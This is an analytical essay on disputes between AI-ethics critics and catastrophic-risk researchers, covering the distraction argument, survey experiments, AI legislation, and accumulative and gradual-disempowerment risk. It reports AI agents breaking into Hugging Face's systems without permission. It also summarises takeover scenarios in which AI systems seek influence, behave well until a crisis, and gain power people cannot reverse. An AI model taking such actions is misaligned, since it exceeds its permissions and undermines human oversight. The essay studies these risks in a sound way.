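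Some companies may benefit from some warnings of catastrophic risk, and many of the people giving these warnings are sincere. Neither fact settles whether the warnings are true.

### Who counts as an expert?

The science writer Philip Ball objects to the assumption that people who build AI know best what it will do to the world. In his Prospect essay *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argues that most of their predictions have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. He recalls that early AI researchers expected machines to think like people within a couple of decades. He thinks journalists have accepted the industry's view of intelligence too easily, including the idea that human thought is a kind of computing. In the same essay, Bender complains that reporters believe insiders, whether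 optimistic or pessimistic, and put critics in a "sceptics box".

Human extinction would involve much more than software, and someone who trains language models may know little about how a virus spreads, how armies guard their weapons or how a government would respond to an attack. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* says that most of the insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields in which they expect the disaster to begin. The article compares their competing percentage estimates of the risk to a late-night argument in a dormitory.

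Ball finds it odd that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old he calls a junior researcher, set off an international panic. Marcus thinks Coxon's timescale is absurd but defends him against claims that he was an entry-level employee, since Coxon had worked on a technical team at OpenAI for more than two years. In his view, Coxon was in a good position to describe what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, but had no special knowledge of whether humanity will survive until 2030.

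This distinction is more useful than dismissing everyone in the industry. Insiders see tests and plans that outsiders don't, so their evidence about what models do deserves attention even when their forecasts don't. They may also have mixed motives. Big Technology notes that speaking out can lead to book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but says this doesn't invalidate the warnings.

Critics have made bad technical judgements too. Bender and Hanna compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toy that gives random answers, and denied that they could reason. Even The Contrarian, which shares much of their outlook, now describes AI agents as very good at mathematics. A linguist who correctly explains how people misread a chatbot can still misjudge what the software can do. Assessing catastrophic risk requires people who understand computer security, biology and government, as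 well as people who have studied the harm that software does in benefits offices.

### Positions in between

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but took decades to do it. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital may need years to reorganise its work around it, and safety rules slow adoption further where mistakes could cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think this delay gives people time to keep AI under control.

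*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, accepts that AI can cause harm. It recommends resilience, which means making institutions better able to withstand many kinds of accidents and attacks, over measures designed to stop a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor are especially wary of restricting powerful AI to a few companies for safety's sake, because a society that depends on those companies could be more fragile. Later that year, they published a joint statement with some of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Both sides agreed that such AI, if it came soon, would not be a normal technology.

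Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform every hospital or factory overnight, but it is less reassuring when an agent can get into a system without permission. Hugging Face hadn't decided to give OpenAI's agents access to its systems, so caution about adopting them could not have protected it.

AlgorithmWatch also says that it takes long-term risks seriously. It objects that many people treat superintelligence as certain and ask only how to make it safe, when the public could first decide which systems it wants built. Loi and colleagues propose assessing how a system affects people's fundamental rights, with the people affected taking part. They go too far when they say that genuine dialogue with longtermists is impossible while longtermists keep their present methods, because someone can calculate expected deaths and still support a claimant's right to appeal.

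Richards and colleagues would continue some research on extinction, particularly on AI systems that manipulate people, because it is useful now. They object only to ranking extinction by AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. In practice, their disagreement with many signatories of the 2023 statement is about how much to spend and how soon.

### How critics answered the events of 2026

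The break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation divided the critics, particularly on the political left. Richard Seymour, a British socialist writer quoted by Phillips, called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a public-relations game. Nathan Robinson, who publishes a left-wing American magazine, asked how AI could kill literally everyone. The technology critic Paris Marx was more measured, writing in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that we shouldn't assume the industry is the most trustworthy source on where its technology is going. The website Zeteo paired the essay with one by Nate Soares, who believes the threat is real and urgent.

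Phillips agrees with the critics about hype but thinks they draw the wrong conclusion from it. He lists earlier scares that came to nothing, such as the fear that a particle collider would create black holes and swallow the Earth. But he says the moral of "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" is that wolves exist and that false alarms stop people from responding to them. In his view, one can doubt extinction and still expect advanced AI to be far more dangerous than the critics admit. This distinction partly answers Robinson's demand for a mechanism. The demand is reasonable, and the lack of a convincing mechanism is a good reason to doubt that everyone will die, but harm short of extinction, such as an attack on banks, wouldn't require a secret laboratory.

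Futrelle, writing in the left-wing magazine The Nation, argues that readers should be afraid and demand strict regulation. He notes that the agents at Hugging Face needed only good coordination and persistence, not superhuman intelligence. Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, accuses "deniers" of changing their argument when it fails, first calling AI a silly parrot and then a financial bubble. The accusation is only partly fair, since a technology can be powerful and still attract more investment than it will repay.

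In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix argues that AI is a series of political projects as well as a source of exaggerated claims, and that ending the exaggeration would solve hardly any of its problems. For instance, a surveillance system that works well may threaten people's freedom more than one that keeps failing. On this view, critics can stop relying on the claim that AI doesn't work and accept that it is becoming more capable, without giving up their main concerns.

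Gebru hasn't accepted the new warnings. MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA* summarises her complaint that politicians write laws in response to press releases instead of consulting independent mathematicians. She was referring to the shrinking gap between an AI company's announcement and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, who in September announced plans to permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI. In a later CNN interview, reported in Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she objected to treating AI mainly as a national security issue, because that can take decisions about AI out of public debate.

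Sanders and Gebru both want to restrain the companies, so they might support many of the same rules on disclosure and liability. But they would disagree about a ban, which Sanders wants in order to stop a machine before anyone can build it. Gebru thinks passing such a law means accepting the companies' own claims about what they are about to make.

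## Does concern about catastrophe draw attention away from present harm?

The best experiments so far show no consistent sign that warnings about catastrophe make people worry less about present harm. The evidence about legislatures and funders is weaker, but recent setbacks to rules on ordinary decision systems have better explanations than fear of extinction. Critics of the focus on catastrophe have a good point about how legislators write laws, because a rule that covers only the largest AI developers will usually not apply to hiring software or benefit checks.

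### The argument in steps

Critics usually make the distraction argument in a sentence or two of an interview or opinion piece. Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt it from such remarks as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy, while arguing that they should regulate themselves.
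- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Political leaders concentrate their legislation on AI that may exist one day.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harm AI causes today. It follows logically that such talk does distract, so anyone who disagrees has to reject a premise.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that worry about catastrophe explains either the investment in AI or executives' influence over policy. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold after 2022, to US$25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. Executives have also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing the risks down. As for legislation, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic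 risk from the largest models. He said it could burden the state's AI companies and overlooked smaller, specialised models that might do as much damage.

The second premise is that attention is a fixed quantity, so more for one danger means less for another. Swoboda and colleagues reply that interest in one danger of a technology can spread to its other dangers. They accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend months cleaning training data, which might do nothing to prevent a loss of control. But they find the argument largely unsupported.

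One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter and campaigns on existential risk. That is a reason to check their examples, and some are weak. To show that companies don't dwell on future risks, they cite Google's embarrassment over inaccurate AI images and a complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to silence its staff. Those two episodes from 2024 are poor evidence about an industry whose leaders signed a White House accord on superintelligence in September 2026. Still, people who argue that concern about catastrophe draws attention away from present harm have rarely offered evidence that it does.

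### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument on ordinary readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

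Each experiment had four main groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

Participants then rated statements about AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome "or be capable of causing" it, which the researchers call capability. The researchers came to think that this question mixed up how probable an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment participants rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third, they answered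 all three questions.

The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
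| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | No |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction allows for results that look significant by chance, which were likely because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

Only one of the seven results about immediate harm supports the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The corrected p-value was 0.051, so close to the usual threshold of 0.05 that missing it is a poor reason to dismiss the result. A better reason to discount it is that the third experiment, which was larger, found a slight rise instead. The only statistically significant change in views of immediate harm was an increase.

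In the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally. The end of humanity would have a far greater impact than the immediate harms, so these ratings suggest that some participants weren't picturing it when they rated existential harm.

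These experiments can't settle what happens in institutions. A participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee with time for only one subject has to choose. Reading five headlines also doesn't have the same effect as years of news coverage. An experiment that supplies the headlines can't measure the effect of an editor dropping a story about benefit claimants to make room for one about extinction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones.

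Arvind Narayanan, whose work on AI as a normal technology puts him closer to the critics, welcomed the paper and admitted he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thinks concern about catastrophe has distracted neither individuals nor the coalitions that lobby for laws. In his view, the two sides have often benefited from each other's efforts since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, even though they generally don't want to work together.

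### Which warnings persuade people?

Some people who worry about catastrophe complain of the opposite, that hardly anyone is listening to them. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 people to learn which warnings would make Americans sign a petition or contact a representative. Three messages addressed each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

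Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. On average, each person saw a given message about three times. Participants could rate everything highly in the headline experiments but not here, so this test is closer to the competition for attention that critics have in mind.

Jobs did best, followed by children. Existential risk did worst overall, and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. It did a little better among 18- to 24-year-olds, who placed it fourth. A message that does this poorly is unlikely to be drawing people's attention away from the other themes.

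Inequality, the theme closest of the six to biased scores and wrongful benefit debts, also did badly. Campaigners for benefit claimants may therefore find it harder to compete with stories about lost jobs, or about children and chatbots, than with stories about extinction. The test has limits, since people's opinions of a message don't show whether they would act on it. It also used only three messages per theme, so one unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

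Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement on extinction. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The researchers advise people who fear catastrophe to campaign on jobs and children first, then press for rules that would also reduce the larger danger. If campaigners take this advice, worry about catastrophe will bring more publicity to some present harms, though not necessarily to unfair decision systems.

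### Funding and research

Funding is a better test than opinion, but the available figures are old. Swoboda and colleagues cite indicators from 2023, which show that searches for AI ethics and related harms had grown or held steady and that funders were still supporting organisations that work on them. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave US$1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded. The foundation's previous grant to the League, in 2021, was US$570,000 over five years. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than US$200 million for work on AI's current harms.

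These figures make a sudden collapse in funding implausible. They don't show whether the same organisations would have received more if nobody had been talking about extinction. Grants can also take many months to approve, so a slower change might not have appeared by the end of 2023.

Researchers in AI ethics and those in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent dangerous behaviour by AI systems, mostly ignore each other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety. It used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. By this measure, 95.4 per cent were disengaged. Of the rest, 72 put the two fields' concerns side by side without discussing their differences, 59 tried to build something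 jointly, and 32 rejected the other field's approach. Only 1.5 per cent of ethics papers were in this last group, though that was more than four times the share of safety papers.

The exact percentages are uncertain. When the researchers checked a sample themselves, they agreed with the model only moderately at first. Their agreement improved after they read the model's reasons, so the final agreement figure is not fully independent of the model. But *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, also found two tight clusters with fragile links between them.

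Ethics researchers have evidently gone on studying unfairness without paying much attention to extinction, which counts against the idea that concern about catastrophe has taken over their field. It could still affect recruitment, if talented students who might have studied benefit systems choose AI safety instead. Because the two fields are separate, researchers in one can also spend years rediscovering what researchers in the other already know.

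### Did fear of catastrophe delay the laws?

In 2023, the risk of human extinction from AI was discussed in the White House and 10 Downing Street, according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to Nature's editorial against doomsday talk. That November, Britain held an AI Safety Summit that concentrated on existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues think this focus was natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits discuss global warming rather than local air pollution. Even so, a summit has a limited agenda, and this one is the clearest case of catastrophic risk taking up most of it.

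*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, although the committee didn't rule out catastrophe.

American states have since passed laws on both present harm and frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. On present harm, California in 2026 banned employers from firing people on the decision of AI alone, and Connecticut has SB 5. On frontier models, Illinois has SB 315 and New York has the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). If fear of catastrophe were crowding out other legislation, we might expect to see only frontier laws. The existence of both kinds is only weak evidence against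 crowding out, because nobody can count the bills that legislators didn't have time to write.

The most important setback for people affected by ordinary decision systems is the delay of the EU AI Act's special duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Companies were due to start complying on 2 August 2026. Six days before that, an amending law came into force and moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). Systems built into products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028.

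The amendment delayed checks on hiring tools but not the Act's duties on general-purpose models, the kind that people who fear catastrophe care about most. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) points out that the duties on models already applied, so they had no future starting date to postpone. The distraction argument would predict this difference in treatment, but the difference doesn't necessarily support the argument.

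The official reasons for the delay were practical and economic. The European Commission said that governments had been slow to appoint authorities to enforce the rules, and that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. It feared higher costs and slower innovation. The final text from the Council of the EU also mentions the late standards. In Politis' *Council Gives Final Approval to Simplified EU Artificial Intelligence Rules*, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna presents the change as a step towards competitiveness.

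The AI changes were also part of a much broader effort to loosen European regulation. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists ten packages in this effort, covering areas including farming, chemicals, cars and defence. Fear of superintelligence can't explain why the EU wants simpler rules in areas like farming.

Politicians may have had a motive they didn't state, but it is more likely to have been pressure from companies that disliked the duties than fear of extinction, which would hardly make anyone want fewer checks on AI. The European Parliament also addressed a present harm in the same law. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that Parliament added a ban on software that makes fake nude images of people without their consent, after a scandal involving the chatbot Grok.

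The American setbacks have no obvious connection with concern about catastrophe either. President Trump's order against disparate impact theory applied to civil rights enforcement in general, and New York City's hiring-software law, Local Law 144, was weakened because the agency responsible waited for complaints. Frontier rules have met similar resistance. Newsom cited the burden on companies in his 2024 veto, and the White House accord is voluntary. Trippenbach and colleagues expect American policy to favour the industry unless the public demands otherwise. On this evidence, shared opposition threatens both kinds of law more than competition between their supporters does.

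### Rules that help with both dangers, and rules that don't

Trippenbach and colleagues list several measures that could reduce both present and catastrophic harm: safety tests before release, independent audits, liability, transparency and protection for whistleblowers. Incident reports could also reduce both. Some other remedies help with only one kind of harm.

| Remedy | Hiring tool or benefit check | Frontier model |
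|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Can find wrong or biased decisions | Can test whether agents exceed their permissions |
| Compulsory incident reports | Can reveal a pattern of wrongful debts or rejections | Can reveal break-ins and failed safeguards |
| Liability | Can compensate the victims | Can deter carelessness, but can't undo a catastrophe |
| Explanation and appeal | Lets a person correct a mistake | Little help against an agent that escapes control |
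| Rules for the largest developers | Usually don't apply | Cover the most capable systems |

Incident reports would have been particularly useful in Australia, where the appeals tribunal overturned Robodebt debts without publishing its decisions. A duty to report repeated errors could have exposed the unlawful method years earlier. Engineers investigating rogue agents similarly need reports because a failure at one company may soon happen at another.

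The distraction argument is strongest for the last row of the table. Suppose a law required audits only of developers that had spent more than US$100 million training a model. A CV-ranking program that cost US$2 million would be exempt even if it rejected a million applicants a year. Robodebt's simple averaging would be exempt under any threshold based on computing power.

The White House accord has the same gap. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reports that it covers internal controls and an external auditor. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, but Workday and HireVue did not, so it does nothing for a job applicant whom their software wrongly rejects. The accord would distract from such harm if politicians treated it as having dealt with AI in general.

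Even where the two groups of researchers want the same thing, they often want it for different purposes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both regard weak governance as a danger, but ethics researchers mainly want rules that hold somebody accountable, while safety researchers want rules that make systems reliable. The concern that people cannot challenge an automated decision appeared almost entirely in the ethics papers. None of the 59 papers that tried to join the fields dealt with making systems robust against attack, although a fifth of the disengaged papers did.

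### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

Some researchers had tried to reconcile the two groups before the quarrel of 2023. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" were misleading because they combine four separate questions: whether the AI exists yet, how soon its effects will be felt, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they could be. For example, a hiring model that every large employer uses is existing technology, but nobody knows how much damage it could do over twenty years, so somebody worried about it doesn't belong clearly to either group.

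*Bridging the gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposes that the groups cooperate on particular policies without first settling their deeper differences. It borrows the legal idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same decision for different reasons. For instance, a lawyer for benefit claimants and a researcher who fears extinction could both vote for independent audits while still disagreeing about which danger is worse.

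Such an agreement is easiest to keep while it stays general. A bill has to define which systems to audit, and the lawyer and the researcher may want different definitions. They could solve this by covering any system whose model is very capable or whose output decides how an institution treats people. The EU's AI Act already has separate duties for general-purpose models and for high-risk uses such as hiring, but employers and their suppliers now have until December 2027 to comply with the high-risk duties.

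## Could harm from ordinary systems grow into a catastrophe?

Accumulative risk is the possibility that many smaller harms weaken a society's institutions until it can't recover from a shock. A lawyer for benefit claimants and a researcher who fears human extinction might therefore be worried about the same danger at different stages. The smaller harms are well documented. There is much less evidence that they weaken whole institutions, and only argument supports the claim that the damage could become permanent.

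### A collapse in many small steps

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates two ways that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, such as Bostrom's machine turning everyone into paper clips. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from disruptions that are each survivable, much as climate change builds up from emissions that are each trivial. She describes the build-up using systems analysis, which studies how a disturbance in one part of a network affects the rest:

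1. AI systems do separate, local harm. For example, one program might spread fake news stories while another profiles people unfairly and a third puts people out of work.
2. The harm spreads and weakens institutions, because the economy, politics and the armed forces depend on one another. A government might increase surveillance, meet resistance and respond with still more surveillance, until democracy suffers.
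3. Society loses resilience, and with it the ability to correct its mistakes. Each new disruption becomes more likely to make the others worse.
4. A shock arrives that people would once have survived. Failures spread from one system to the next, and society never recovers.

A society can lose resilience without visible signs until a crisis comes. Suppose the courts in two countries can each settle 2,000 complaints about automated decisions a year. The first country receives 1,000 complaints a year and the second receives 1,900, so neither has a backlog. If a crisis brings each country 5,000 extra complaints, the first will clear them in five years and the second will need 50. Recovery takes S/(C − A) years, where S is the number of extra cases, C is the number the courts can settle in a year and A is the number that normally arrive in a year. As A approaches C, the recovery time grows without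 limit.

Kasirzadeh illustrates her mechanism with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake news has made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance is everywhere. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

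Ordinary decision systems play a small part in this story. Unfair profiling is one of the background conditions, but removing it would hardly change the plot, while removing the cyberattack might prevent the collapse. The story also includes AI-designed pathogens, which could kill huge numbers of people even in a country with healthy institutions. The story reasonably supports the claim that a divided society would cope badly with a disaster, but gives much weaker support to the claim that biased scores could help cause a collapse.

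Many simple programs and the people misusing them could do the damage, so the mechanism doesn't require goal-directed systems. Some systems in the story do seem goal-directed, though, such as AI assistants that adjust how they manipulate each person based on that person's responses.

One of the two objections Kasirzadeh answers in the paper is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but it gives little support for a permanent collapse, because the world economy recovered.

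The other objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh thinks the complexity makes her account more realistic and shows what governments should monitor. But she leaves the question of how much harm would be dangerous to later research. Until somebody answers it, the theory will be hard to test, because if no collapse happens, society may simply not have reached the threshold.

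### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow loss of human control that could happen without any shock. They observe that markets and governments serve people partly because of explicit influence, such as voting and boycotts, but also because they depend on people. Labour receives about 60 per cent of American GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent, so companies have to attract both workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can all refuse to cooperate.

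Automation could make governments and companies need people much less. If AI systems did most of the work, strikes would lose their force and people would lose the wages they spend as customers. Governments would collect most of their taxes from AI businesses, so they would have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them. Automated police and armies would be less likely to refuse an order. A country or company that kept people in charge could fall behind its competitors. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar process, in which nobody intends to give up authority but people gradually lose the skills they would need to take it back.

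Governments could tax AI businesses and give the money to people who have lost their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. They describe a milder outcome in which people stay prosperous but decide very little, and a worse one in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford basic necessities.

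The best historical evidence for this argument comes from rentier states, which get most of their revenue from oil or similar sources. They need less from their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them. Kulveit and colleagues think the opposite happened in South Korea and Taiwan, where the need for educated workers helped bring about democracy. But a government that can do without its citizens' taxes doesn't always stop answering to them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

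People and institutions could bring this about by following their own incentives, even if no AI system sought power. But it would require AI that can replace people in nearly every kind of work, which a benefit check or a hiring score can't do. Robodebt was a small step in this direction because it took human officers out of most cases.

### Getting what we can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses proxies to explain a similar outcome. He starts from the fact that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure quickly. A program can try many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep the ones that work. It can't use this method to learn how to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because nobody can quickly measure whether he decided well.

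Christiano expects AI to become much better at achieving measurable goals, and society to gradually shift towards those goals as a result. Police who aim to reduce reported crime, for example, might eventually do so by suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures. Investors might own shares that rise in value while their advisers trick them into thinking they have influence.

In Christiano's scenario, people correct some of these proxies at first, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the health-care score. Correcting them eventually becomes too complicated for people, so AI systems do that too, and those systems also pursue something measurable. People get richer for a while, so there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

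This scenario depends more on goal-directed systems than Kasirzadeh's or Kulveit's does. Unlike the health-care score, Christiano's systems search for actions that improve a number, and their combined efforts eventually work against large reforms. They don't need secret goals or a desire for power. The second half of his post is closer to the argument about Omohundro's chess robot. It describes systems that seek influence and behave well until a crisis gives them a chance to keep it.

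Christiano calls the slow version "going out with a whimper". In a comment on the post, Carl Shulman objected that such language makes readers overlook the role of force. He argued that for people to lose control permanently, AI systems would need military power that people couldn't overcome. Christiano made a similar argument in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety. If people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers, he said, they would have no other way to get it done, and the AI workers could stop them from reversing the change.

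### What happened after the benefit scandals

The benefit scandals show how institutions responded to serious harm from automated decisions. Australia stopped Robodebt's averaging after claimants went to court, and the Dutch government resigned after a parliamentary inquiry. In both countries, courts, journalists and politicians still had enough power to force a change.

They were slow to use it, partly because Australia's Ombudsman and the highest Dutch court for benefit cases had at first accepted what officials were doing. Victims in both countries are still waiting for compensation. The Dutch claims system is so far behind that, in the example of the two courts, the Netherlands would have very little spare capacity.

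This is some evidence for the second step in Kasirzadeh's chain, weakened institutions, but it doesn't show that either country became less able to survive an unrelated crisis. The pandemic was a rough test, and neither state collapsed. It began only months after Australia stopped the averaging and was still going on when the Dutch government resigned. One scandal in each country may have done too little harm to have that effect, but nobody has shown how much would be enough.

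*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) looks for evidence of lost resilience in research showing that feedback from other users changes what people say online. It argues that harm from everyday AI use could build up in a similar way and get little attention because no single event would look alarming. That is a good reason to monitor such harm, but a change in how people talk online is far less serious than a society losing its ability to recover.

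*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues that a decline in shared prosperity and worse learning could divide societies and eventually lead to catastrophe. It compares this with the industrial revolution. The comparison supports the prediction of upheaval but counts against that of permanent collapse, because industrial countries survived and became much richer.

Permanence is the part of the chain with the least evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that more automation isn't enough to show an existential loss of control. People would have to lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Robodebt's victims had very little influence over their debts for several years, but they could still go to court.

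Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these corrections happened while governments still needed people, so they don't show what would happen once governments no longer did. That is true, but benefit claimants are a useful test of the argument because many of them were out of work and paying little income tax when the government pursued them. Their weak position may help explain why officials could easily ignore them for so long. Yet they won in the end, which suggests that legal rights can protect people even when the state has little economic need of them.

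### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both treat people as onlookers. He says both accounts include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that would reduce it. In the courts example, a scandal might lead the government to appoint more judges, which would raise C and shorten the recovery time. He also expects organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded protection from AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers were.

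He adds that Kulveit and colleagues expect much the same thing to happen everywhere, although the European Union, China and the United States have very different rules and institutions. If one of them kept people in charge, disempowerment wouldn't be global. Kulveit and colleagues consider this case, but expect such a country to lose power to competitors that didn't keep people in charge.

Jedlička's criticism is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and describes people resisting surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss revolt, but they think governments with advanced AI could predict and suppress it. So the disagreement is partly about timing, because resistance has a much better chance before governments can automate their police and armies. Resistance could also do damage itself, and Jedlička thinks fear of advanced AI might cause serious social conflict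 before the technology arrives.

Another critique, the Effective Altruism Forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues assume institutions already serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. If institutions don't, the argument and any remedies that depend on them need another look. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this objection in a footnote, which says that existing institutions don't satisfy everybody and may not be just. Their main argument withstands the objection, because AI could still make imperfect institutions worse. The objection is stronger against their remedies, several of which need governments to act, such as higher taxes on AI revenue and compulsory human oversight of critical decisions. Kulveit and colleagues themselves expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps.

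In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a personal account not written on behalf of his co-authors, Kulveit says that thoughtful people who can discuss other arguments for existential risk often balk at this one. He may be right, but their reluctance isn't evidence that the scenario is likely.

A small group of people, rather than AI systems, could also end up in control. If institutions no longer needed most people, most people could lose their influence, but those who owned the AI businesses and commanded the automated armies might keep theirs. Kulveit and colleagues mention this possibility but argue that AI systems might work too fast, and on too large a scale, for anyone to oversee them. Either outcome would be terrible for nearly everyone, though a dictatorship of people might be easier to overthrow.

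### The argument from human frailty

If catastrophe would come through careless design, use and regulation, perhaps governments could prevent it by dealing with carelessness. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. "Frailty" here includes ignorance, bias, recklessness and selfishness, in organisations as well as individuals. They reconstruct the argument from critics' remarks in the press, and its premises are roughly these:

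1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, we can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant kinds of frailty.
3. We have good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. If we can reduce the risk in this way, and have other reasons to do so, there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence or an AI takeover.

The conclusion is that we needn't spend much on such scenarios. The third premise is easy to accept after Robodebt, because more careful government would have been worthwhile even if nobody had imagined a dangerous superintelligence.

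Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first premise. Several groups of researchers might each do something sensible, and somebody could then combine their results into something dangerous. A defender of the premise could reply that combining them without enough care is itself a form of frailty. But if every harmful outcome counts as a result of frailty, the premise is true of all technology and doesn't help anyone decide what to fix. The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* raises the same difficulty, because a manager who replaces staff to keep her company in business may be neither foolish nor selfish.

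They also reject the fourth premise. Having one good way to reduce a risk is no reason to neglect others, unless there isn't enough money or time to pursue them all. Governments may also need to study extreme scenarios to learn which kinds of carelessness matter most. An official who had only dealt with benefit software might not think to ask whether an AI agent could obtain a password.

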